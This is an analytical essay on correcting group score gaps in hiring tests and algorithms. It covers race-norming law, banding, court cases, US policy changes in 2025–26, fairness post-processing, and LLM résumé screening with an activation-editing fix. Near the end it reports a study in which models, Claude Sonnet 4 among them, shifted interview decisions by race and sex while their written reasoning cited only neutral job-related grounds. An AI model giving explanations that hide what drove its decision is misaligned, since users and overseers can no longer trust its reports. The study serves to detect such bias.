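| Within-group norming | Ranks people only against their own group | Banned |
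| Separate cutoffs | Sets a lower pass mark for one group | Banned |
| Separate lists | Ranks each group separately and takes a set share from each | Very probably banned |
| Banding | Treats scores within a certain range as equal | Courts have allowed it, with limits on the use of race |
| Group-specific scoring | Counts different questions for different groups | Unclear, and banned on a strict reading |
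| Dropping questions | Removes questions that one group finds harder or that predict poorly | Easier to defend if everyone's score uses the same questions |

The wording matters for group-specific scoring. An employer might find that one question about applicants' work history predicts performance among women but not among men. Counting it only for women would make the scores more accurate. Sackett and Wilk thought the law allowed such uses of group membership if they did not increase disparate impact, but the statute does not mention accuracy. It also does not define "test", so lawyers now argue over whether it covers hiring algorithms.

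### Treating close scores as equal

Banding was the alternative closest to the old adjustments, because it also changes how an employer reads scores after people have taken the test. The argument for it starts with measurement error, which means that someone who takes two versions of a test will usually get slightly different scores. Reliability measures how closely such scores agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. It differs from validity, since a test can give very consistent scores and still predict job performance poorly.

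The usual formula for the width of a band is

width = 1.96 × *SD* × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores. The typical error in one person's score is *SD* × √(1 − reliability). Comparing two people involves two such errors, which is where the 2 comes from. The 1.96 is a statistical convention: two people of exactly equal ability would differ by more than the width of the band only 5% of the time.

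For a test with a reliability of 0.88, the band is about 0.96 standard deviations wide. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the top score is 150, everyone who scored 131 or more counts as tied. The band is almost as wide as the gap between average black and white scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery. A less reliable test has a wider band, about 1.5 standard deviations at a reliability of 0.70, so it gives the employer more freedom in choosing whom to hire.

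A wide band can still contain very few people from the lower-scoring group. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants take the test, their averages are one standard deviation apart, and the top score is three standard deviations above the white average. If scores follow a bell curve, the band will contain about 21 white applicants and one black applicant, so drawing lots among them would hardly change who gets the job. According to the Portland State University outline, banding does not always help the lower-scoring group. It helps most when the employer moves the band down each time it hires the top scorer and prefers minority candidates within the band. The effect of banding therefore depends mainly on whether an employer can consider race when choosing within a band.

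San Francisco's police department was under a 1979 consent decree, a court-supervised settlement of a discrimination suit, and its promotion exams still had a disparate impact. The city proposed to treat scores within a band as equal and to choose among those candidates on other grounds, including race. The police union objected, but in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed the city to use race as one factor among several. The ruling is more permissive than Sackett and Wilk's view that employers cannot use minority preference within a band, but a city under a consent decree can use race more freely than an ordinary employer.

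In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), white firefighters argued that banding was race-norming under another name. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, agreed that it would be race-norming if a city adopted bands to make low black scores look higher. But he thought banding itself was a normal way to remove meaningless distinctions, as a school does when it gives letter grades instead of marks out of 100. On this view, whether a city's bands were legal could depend on why it had adopted them.

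The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that banding was illogical. If scores within 0.96 standard deviations of each other count as equal, the last person inside the band is also equal to the first person outside it. Applied consistently, the rule would make all applicants equal, and the employer might as well choose at random. Defenders answer that an employer has to start the comparison somewhere and that the top score is a sensible place.

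This answer does not address the fact that a difference too small to be statistically significant is still some evidence of a difference. If two applicants from the same group score at opposite ends of the band, then on standard assumptions there is about a 97% chance that the higher scorer would also do better on a version of the test with no measurement error, so calling them equal is hard to justify. But if the test has a validity of .30, the higher scorer has only about a 58% chance of doing the job better. Low validity is therefore a better reason than measurement error to ignore the difference, though it would also justify ignoring many differences larger than the band.

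### Redesigning a test and discarding its results

Nassau County, on Long Island, was also under a consent decree and had to produce a police entrance exam with less adverse impact on minority candidates. The exam it gave in 1994 had 25 sections, but the county counted only nine, chosen to keep the exam valid while narrowing the racial gap in scores. White and Latino candidates sued, arguing that they would have scored higher if the county had counted some of the other sections.

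The Second Circuit, which had also decided *Bushey*, ruled for the county in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). It distinguished a wish to reduce an exam's harm to black candidates from a wish to harm everyone else. The county had given all candidates the same exam and scored it the same way, and the plaintiffs still outscored the black candidates on average. The court concluded from the history of section 106 that Congress meant to stop race-norming, different cutoffs for different races, and altering scores by race, and it found that Nassau County had done none of these.

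New Haven, Connecticut, took more care with the design of its tests. In 2003 the city hired a company to write promotion exams for its fire department. The company deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it surveyed staff about what the jobs involved, and about two thirds of the assessors for the oral exam were minorities. The results were still very uneven between racial groups, and the city abandoned them.

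| Exam | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Hispanic pass rate | Eligible for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 64% | 38% | 38% | 7 white, 2 Hispanic |
| Lieutenant | 58% | 32% | 20% | 10 white |

The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out both sets of results and promoted nobody. Frank Ricci, a firefighter with dyslexia, had given up a second job to study and paid an acquaintance $1,000 to read textbooks onto tape. He came sixth of the 77 people who took the lieutenant exam, and he sued with 19 colleagues.

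In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that rejecting the results because of the racial pattern was disparate treatment, even if the city only wanted to obey the law. An employer can do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates was enough in *Bushey*, but in *Ricci* the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

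Kennedy used section 106 to support the decision, reasoning that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it certainly cannot discard the whole test to get a better racial balance. But he also wrote that employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought New Haven had good reason to doubt its exams. The written part counted for 60% of the total because a union contract required it, and the city had never examined whether that weighting suited the job. If Ginsburg was right, the exams had a real fault, but the city noticed it only after seeing who had failed. The ruling makes it risky for an employer to act on a fault found this way unless it can document the fault well.

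### Different fitness standards for men and women

Section 106 covers sex as well as race, but courts have accepted that the same score can mean different things for men and women. Jay Bauer, a trainee at the FBI Academy in 2009, did 29 push-ups in a fitness test that required 30 for men and 14 for women. He sued and won in the trial court, but in *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) the Fourth Circuit set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that an employer may set different numbers for men and women if those numbers represent the same level of fitness and are equally hard for each sex to meet.

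The FBI had calculated its push-up pass marks from the separate results of male and female trainees. This resembles within-group norming, and different pass marks for each sex look like what section 106 forbids. The best defence is that the same number of push-ups indicates different levels of fitness in a man and a woman. The General Aptitude Test Battery had no comparable problem, since a given score meant about the same for black and white workers.

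The defence depends on what the employer wants to measure. The FBI said it was testing general fitness, but a fire department that needs people who can carry a hose up a staircase wants to measure strength itself, because the hose weighs the same for everyone. The Portland State University outline advises against adjusting tests of physical ability because large differences in strength and endurance between the sexes correspond to differences in job performance. It puts the gap in muscular endurance at 1.5 standard deviations.

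### How much the timing matters

The race cases since 1991 suggest that employers can more easily defend changing a test before they use it than changing the results afterwards. There are good reasons for this. Candidates who have studied for an exam can reasonably expect the employer to count it, and before the exam nobody knows who will lose from a change in the questions. It is also harder to rig a test for particular people without knowing their scores.

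*Hayden* fits this description less well than it first appears to, because the county chose which nine sections to count after candidates had answered all 25, using information about how the groups had done. The plaintiffs could complain about lost points only because those points already existed. The county did apply the same scoring rule to everyone. Linda Gottfredson attacked the exam in a 1996 article as racial gerrymandering of a test's content.

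A redesign can also have the same aim and nearly the same effect as an adjustment. An employer might give a test with two unrelated sections. The cognitive section has a validity of .31 and a gap of one standard deviation between two groups, while the other section has a validity of .20 and no gap. The employer can choose how much weight to give each section before anyone takes the test, and the scoring will never use anyone's race.

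| Weight of cognitive section to other section | Validity of the whole test | Gap between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive section only | .31 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 1 | .36 | .71 |
| 1 to 3 | .29 | .32 |
| Other section only | .20 | 0 |

Moving from the cognitive section alone to equal weights improves prediction and narrows the gap, so the employer would have reason to make the change even if it cared nothing about race. Shifting more weight away from the cognitive section after that narrows the gap further only by making the predictions worse. If the employer does this to balance its workforce, it is doing much the same thing as adjusting scores, but less openly and with a greater loss of accuracy. Within-group norming of the equally weighted test would remove the whole gap and still rank people within each group with a validity of .36. Gottfredson, who opposes racial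 preferences, makes a similar point when she calls within-group scoring the race-conscious method that harms prediction least.

Timing therefore protects candidates' expectations, but it does not show whether an employer has repaired a test or only made the adjustment earlier. The change in the test's validity is better evidence. But courts rarely have precise figures, and an employer might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions for a much smaller gap.

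### The retreat from disparate impact since 2025

New York State, Nassau County and New Haven all acted because of disparate impact law, which the federal government has been weakening since April 2025. In an executive order that month, President Donald Trump told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Paretti reports in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that the EEOC then planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. The workers who filed them could still sue on their own.

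On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) interprets disparate impact as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, not as a ban on unequal effects. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) It proposes three limits:

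- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors did not.
- The worker must also identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account.

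The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that almost every hiring method affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for any gap will make decisions by race to avoid one. The opinion's central example is New Haven, where the Supreme Court found that the city had no strong basis for expecting to be liable. The office takes this as proof that the mere threat of a suit can push an employer into discrimination.

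The opinion also rejects the distinction that protected Nassau County. It treats even a racially neutral action as intentional discrimination if the purpose was to change the racial balance. It cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights and a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito in a school admissions case that the Court declined to hear. If courts adopted this position, redesigning an exam to narrow a racial gap would be as suspect as adjusting its scores, even if no one had taken the exam yet. An employer could still replace a test with a better one for reasons unrelated to race, and the gap might narrow as a result.

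Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a reply in November 2026. They argue that the Office of Legal Counsel misdescribed how disparate impact cases work and misread the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The office's opinion guides federal agencies but cannot amend Title VII. Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes.

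Agencies began to act on the opinion within weeks. On 29 June the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that, as a result, an employer accused of discrimination can no longer defend itself by saying it relied on them in good faith. The government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still select people by job-related methods.

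By October 2026 the EEOC had also submitted its proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its published agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. It also said there that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

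Weaker liability gives employers less reason to adjust scores, openly or otherwise. Fear of liability led the Employment Service to race-norm scores, and Gottfredson thinks most employers facing the two kinds of liability choose racial preferences. An employer that can safely use raw scores does not face that choice. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument about incentives is convincing on this point.

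But the same liability gave employers a reason to find out whether their tests worked. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far too burdensome, and for a small employer it may well be. But if the law presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, an employer can use one for years without checking. Studies like the ones that found almost no correlation for toolmakers might never happen, because no one would have a legal reason to pay for them.

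The gaps may also become harder to see. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that private employers with at least 100 workers have filed since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, report that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the figures may encourage employers to discriminate. Civil rights groups responded that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. An employer that doesn't count the people its test excludes or check the test against job performance will have no reason to adjust the scores and no way to know whether the test needs repair.

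## Hiring algorithms: separate thresholds or a retrained model

Many employers now use a prediction model where they might once have used a test. The developer trains the model on people whose job performance is known, and the model then scores each new applicant, often by estimating the chance that they will do the job well. If the scores exclude one group far more than another, the developer can adjust the scores, as the Employment Service did, or change the model.

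Xian and Zhao (2024) describe three kinds of fix in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some examples more weight. In-processing changes the training objective to penalize differences between groups as well as wrong predictions. Post-processing leaves the finished model alone and changes its scores or thresholds, which makes it an output correction. Xian and Zhao note that cleaning the data does not guarantee a fair model. Post-processing requires the fewest resources, and a company that rents a large model may have no other option.

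### Equal chances for good workers

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents the best-known version of post-processing. Its criterion, equal opportunity, requires the true-positive rate, which in hiring is the share of good workers who pass, to be the same in every group. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires the false-positive rate, the share of poor workers who pass, to be the same in every group. If every worker is either good or poor, equalised odds is the performance fairness that the National Academies committee defended in 1989, and equal opportunity is the half of it that applies to good workers.

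Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 80, 60, 40 or 20, and in each of two groups, the score equals the percentage of people with that score who would do the job well. The model then has predictive fairness.

| Score | Group A applicants | Good workers among them | Group B applicants | Good workers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45 | 36 | 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
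| 20 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The developer trains this model in the ordinary way. It then takes people whose job performance it knows and works out, for each group, what share of the good workers would pass at each possible pass mark. With a pass mark of 60 for everyone, 48 of the 60 good workers in group A pass (80%), but only 20 of the 40 in group B do (50%). Lowering group B's pass mark to 40 lets through 32 of its good workers, which is also 80%. The developer compares 80% with other possible rates and picks the one at which wrong decisions cost the employer least. From then on, the software needs only an applicant's score and group to decide whether they pass.

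These pass marks achieve equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because 43% of the poor workers in group A pass, compared with 47% in group B. Unless everyone passes or everyone fails, no pair of pass marks gives the two groups equal pass rates for both good and poor workers. To achieve equalised odds, the employer would have to draw lots among some applicants, which would make its decisions about group A as inaccurate as those about group B.

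Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and calculated its profit under several rules.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Same share of each racial group qualifies | 69.8% |

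The last rule has the same effect as within-group norming. For the General Aptitude Test Battery, norming and the committee's performance-based adjustment hardly differed, but here equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as equal shares. The researchers also argue that their criterion puts the cost of poor prediction on the lender, who can improve the predictions. They recommend post-processing only when a developer can no longer get better data or inputs.

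Post-processing cannot show what caused the gap it corrects. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary credit scores. One uses something like the language a borrower speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the borrower's race. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between races. The researchers chose the numbers so that scores, races and repayments have an identical statistical pattern in both cases. Post-processing therefore makes the same correction in both, although it cancels racial profiling in the first and compensates for unequal wealth in the second. Someone has to know what the inputs mean to tell the two cases apart.

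### When retraining does better

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. In one of them, adapted here to hiring, two groups are the same size, and 95% of group A but only 5% of group B would be good workers. A work sample identifies good and poor workers correctly 90% of the time in each group. A yes-or-no model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will accept all of group A and reject all of group B. It will not use the work sample, because the results would not change any of its answers.

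Everyone in a group now has the same score, so post-processing cannot separate good workers from poor ones within a group. To give good workers the same chance in both groups, and poor workers the same chance in both groups, it must ignore the model and accept everyone, reject everyone or draw lots. Each of these options is wrong half the time. A model trained from the start to satisfy equalised odds would use the work sample and be wrong only 10% of the time. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that developers need to build fairness into training. Their own procedure does this with half of the data and uses the other half to make a further correction after training.

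Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such failures in real data and found none. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys, to predict outcomes such as income or employment. For each of the five main census tasks, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.

Cruz and Hardt thought that earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing. Some had compared a fairness method built on a strong model with post-processing applied to a weaker one. Others had required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal while allowing its rivals some inequality. They therefore began by undoing each model's fairness constraint, choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate. They then took the most accurate of the resulting models and post-processed it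 to every level of inequality that a developer might accept. On every task, this model matched or beat all the others at every level.

Early fixes also contributed to this result. On three of the five census tasks, the researchers had trained the most accurate model with a fairness method, which apparently improved its predictions. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, reached a similar result on four public policy problems. Group-specific thresholds consistently removed the gaps in true-positive rates, while many changes to the data or the training worked on only some of the problems.

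The two sets of results are compatible because post-processing can use only the information in the model's score. In the work-sample case, a model that reported probabilities instead of yes or no would give members of group A 99% with a good work sample and 68% with a bad one, and members of group B 32% and 1%. A developer could set thresholds of 90% for group A and 20% for group B. These would select exactly the people with good work samples, making the corrected model as accurate as the retrained one. Late correction did harm only because the original model's yes-or-no output discarded the information needed to do this.

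Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if a score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's chances, the post-processed version is close to the best possible fair model. Cruz and Hardt suggest that standard methods get this close on tables of data such as census records. They did not test text or images, so their result may not hold for a model that reads résumés.

### Unfairness within a group

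Equal selection rates for men and women do not show which women are selected. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) examined this using 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed names and pronouns, then trained models to predict each person's occupation, a task that recruiters might use to find candidates. Another model estimated how closely each biography resembled typical women's biographies, compared with men's.

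The researchers then looked only at the women in each occupation. In male-dominated occupations, the models were more confident about women whose biographies read more like men's. The researchers called this pattern social norm bias and measured it with a correlation across all the occupations. A value of 0 would mean that the style a model favours is unrelated to which sex dominates the occupation, and 1 would mean that the two go together perfectly.

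| How the model represents text | Fix | Gap in true-positive rates | Social norm bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Group thresholds | 0 | .80 |
| Word counts | Adversarial training | .14 | .41 |
| Word embeddings | Group thresholds | 0 | .85 |
| Word embeddings | Adversarial training | .15 | .55 |
| BERT | Group thresholds | 0 | .46 |
| BERT | Reweighted data | .11 | .46 |

Adversarial training teaches a model to make predictions that a second model cannot use to guess the person's sex. It reduced social norm bias considerably but left a gap between men and women that group thresholds removed. Group thresholds left social norm bias unchanged because they do not change the order of people within a group. Similarly, adding five points to every woman's résumé score would still leave a woman who lost ten points for attending a women's college ranked below an equally good woman who went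 elsewhere.

Some of the bias in these figures may be harmless. The word "computer" is slightly more typical of men's biographies, but a model can reasonably use it to recognise a software engineer. When Cheng and colleagues counted only words irrelevant to the occupation, the figure for word embeddings fell from .85 to .60 with group thresholds and from .55 to .13 with adversarial training. For BERT it was close to zero with every fix tested. The study is therefore good evidence about the limits of thresholds but weak evidence that recent language models have this fault.

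Retraining may not fix the cause of a gap either. Kim (2017) points out in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that women might be less productive in some workplaces because they lack mentors or face sexual harassment. A model could predict their productivity accurately and still pass the effects of the harassment on to the next applicants. If supervisors' ratings are biased, equalising error rates would not help, because the developer would be measuring errors against those ratings.

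### Whether the 1991 ban covers these fixes

Group-specific thresholds are different cutoff scores, which section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids on employment-related tests. A vendor could argue that its model is not a "test", but that would be a large risk.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) suggests that vendors were not using separate thresholds for different groups. It reviews what 18 sellers of algorithmic hiring assessments published on their websites in April of that year. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or the adverse impact of their own products. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, explained their methods in some detail. They built a model and compared how often different groups passed. If the pass rates differed too much, they removed or gave less weight to inputs that correlated strongly with the protected trait, then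 tested the model again. They used information about race and sex while building the model, but the finished model did not receive it.

Like Gottfredson, the researchers note that within-group scoring could in theory equalise pass rates with less loss of accuracy than removing inputs, which can discard useful information. They think vendors avoid it because of the 1991 ban. The law has therefore pushed vendors away from what is probably the most accurate correction. However, removing inputs can at least change how candidates rank within a group, which might reduce social norm bias.

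The vendors' approach can also hide a weak model. Once the vendor has adjusted a model to satisfy the four-fifths rule, the Uniform Guidelines no longer require anyone to check whether the model predicts job performance, or whether it predicts better for one group than for another.

The law on this approach was also unsettled. The researchers knew of no court case about it in 2019, and legal scholars disagreed about what *Ricci v. DeStefano* meant for algorithms. Kim reports that Kroll, Huey and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), thought the decision might stop an employer from correcting an algorithm after an audit revealed a disparate impact. They therefore recommended designing for fairness from the beginning instead of relying on audits alone.

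Kim considers this a misreading. New Haven threw out the results of identifiable firefighters who had already taken the exam, whereas an employer that revises an algorithm for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. Kim's reading seems better, since the Supreme Court said employers may consider fairness when designing a test. But it does not make group-specific thresholds lawful, because section 106 makes no exception for different cutoffs that an employer sets in advance.

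Training with a fairness penalty has a better chance. The finished model can apply one formula to everybody without using anyone's race, as the scoring of Nassau County's police exam did. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim criticises scholars who assume that an algorithm needs a special defence as affirmative action whenever its developer considered race. Kim thinks they should first ask whether the developer treated anyone differently because of race.

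A fairness penalty would still count as intentional discrimination under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026, because its whole purpose is to narrow a racial gap. If courts accept that view, vendors will be safe only if they can show they retrained the model to improve its predictions.

The legal distinction between adjusting scores and retraining is also less clear mathematically. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on that raises or lowers a finished model's scores to reduce unfairness while changing them as little as possible. The add-on uses the same information about an applicant as the original model and does not need to know the applicant's group. For a family of simple models that includes linear regression, *FRAPPÉ* proves that this gives the same result as retraining the whole model with a fairness penalty. In experiments with other models,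 the two approaches achieved similar trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The add-on adjusts scores after the model has produced them, but not by race. A court that banned it and allowed retraining might be treating two identical sets of hiring decisions differently.

### The same preference in European law

Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020) argue in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* that European Union law also makes late corrections harder to defend. In its decisions on affirmative action, the EU's Court of Justice was fairly lenient in *Badeck* about measures an employer takes before first ranking the candidates, but stricter in *Marschall* about changing a ranking afterwards. At that later stage, an employer may not automatically prefer one group and must consider each candidate's circumstances, such as the difficulties a single parent faces. Changes to data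 or training resemble the measures in *Badeck*, while post-processing resembles the later changes in *Marschall*.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that the distinction makes sense for algorithms. With post-processing, a developer can specify exactly how far to move the results, while a change to the data or the training might go too far and harm the other group more than necessary. They suggest one standard for changes to the data, the training or the results. Employers could use any of the three if people meaningfully reviewed the results, though reviewers could concentrate on cases that raise a particular legal concern, such as individual hardship.

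Under EU law, whether an employer can justify a gap also depends on its cause. A gap that results from biased training data or badly chosen inputs is hard to justify, while one that reflects a real difference between the groups in something relevant to the job is easier. But no one can identify the cause from scores and outcomes alone, as Hardt and colleagues show with their two credit scores. Rejected applicants usually have even less information, because discrimination law generally gives them no right to see the data or the model. Hacker and colleagues think data protection law could help, since it gives people rights of access and lets regulators audit algorithms, though the regulators are short of money and sometimes of expertise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Kim now makes a comparable argument about the United States and wants broader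 regulation of algorithms alongside discrimination law.

The legal preference for earlier fixes has some merit. With separate thresholds, an applicant from group A who scored 40 fails while an applicant from group B with the same score passes, only because of their group. If the developer retrained the model instead, a similar number of people might gain and lose, but everyone would have a new score and face the same pass mark. The applicant from group A might still lose the job because the developer wanted a smaller gap between the groups, and would have no way to find out.

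## Language models that screen résumés: instructions against bias or edits inside the model

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can easily try to correct bias by adding an instruction to the prompt to ignore race and sex. To test whether this works, researchers usually give the model the same résumé under different names and compare the decisions. A gap in such a test is disparate treatment, because only the names differ. With the General Aptitude Test Battery, an employment test, the gap between groups was already in the raw scores. Similarly, a model can pass the name test and still reject one group far more often than another if the groups' résumés differ.

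### An instruction that overshot

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reported an early test of such instructions. The researchers asked a model whether a law professor should admit a student to a popular course. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance exam score and grades, taken from a 1990s survey of American law students. The researchers changed only the race and compared how likely the model was to answer yes.

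Without any instruction, their largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an identical white one. When the researchers asked for recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student" and had the model write out how to avoid discrimination before it answered, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student than the white one. Race made a bigger difference than it had without the instruction, in the opposite direction.

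The overshoot also depended on how much training on human ratings the model had received. With the instruction alone, the model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of this training, treated the two groups about equally after 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Unlike group-specific thresholds, an instruction relies on whatever the model has learned about fairness, so the developer cannot tell in advance how far it will move the results. Ganguli and colleagues found this reliance appealing because nobody had to give the model a statistical definition of discrimination.

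They also wrote that over-correction "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions meant to remedy historical injustices, if local law allows it. In 2026, Fox News' *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices* presented this as an argument by Amanda Askell, one of the researchers, for intentional discrimination. The article wrongly attributed the two results to two AIs, one of them trained without human corrections, when they came from one model given different prompts. It also left out that the researchers took no position on which outcome was better.

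### What realistic details did to the instructions

Later models did well on simple tests of this kind, especially with an instruction against bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held in conditions closer to real recruitment. They took just over a hundred real résumés of IT workers and signalled race and sex with a name and pronouns, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)". They used four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet) and four open models, whose weights anyone can download.

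Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness. One explicitly prohibited both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt was otherwise bare, the instructions seemed to work, and the average racial gap in each open model was below 2 points.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small, one of the open models, rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. With the shortest instruction, this model recommended interviews for 44% of Black candidates and 30% of white candidates with the same résumés. The commercial models developed average racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever the details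 produced a clear gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

The researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the gap's direction, but the gap stayed about as large. It was also in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed most of the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

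Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex as a reason. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying that skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

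These tests were more realistic than earlier ones but still differed noticeably from real hiring. The prompts contained a lot about company culture but very little about the job. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *Race and gender bias as an example*, one of the researchers accepted this criticism and explained that most of the résumés would not have suited any one detailed job description.

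Other prompts have been no more reliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a statement encouraging diversity and a request that the model explain its reasoning. Neither consistently reduced the gap between men and women, and the request for reasoning made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate at all.

### Moving every applicant to a neutral point

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and sex by editing their internal activations. The method relies on the finding that networks often represent a concept as a direction, meaning that many activations shift together in a fixed pattern as the concept becomes more present. The edit has four steps, shown here for race.

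1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, in versions that signal different races. At each layer of the network, average the activations for the white versions and for the Black versions.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. This is the race direction, *u*.
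3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, measure how far each activation *v* lies along *u* and move it to *b*, leaving everything at right angles to *u* as it was.

The last step is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 7, the midpoint is 5. An activation at 6.4 moves back by 1.4 and one at 2 moves forward by 3, so both end up at 5. The software makes the same edit for sex, and repeats both at every layer and for every piece of text. The researchers had first tried moving everything to zero instead of the midpoint, but this severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

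The method works only on the open models, because it requires access to the activations. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured white candidates. The last column gives the change in percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

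| Model | Bare prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details and edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit nearly eliminated the average gap in all four models, and the loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Some gaps under individual instructions were larger than the averages. With the shortest instruction, the edited Mistral model accepted 67 of 222 white versions and 60 of 222 Black versions, a gap of 3.2 points in favour of white candidates. That difference of seven decisions could easily be due to chance. With another instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points.

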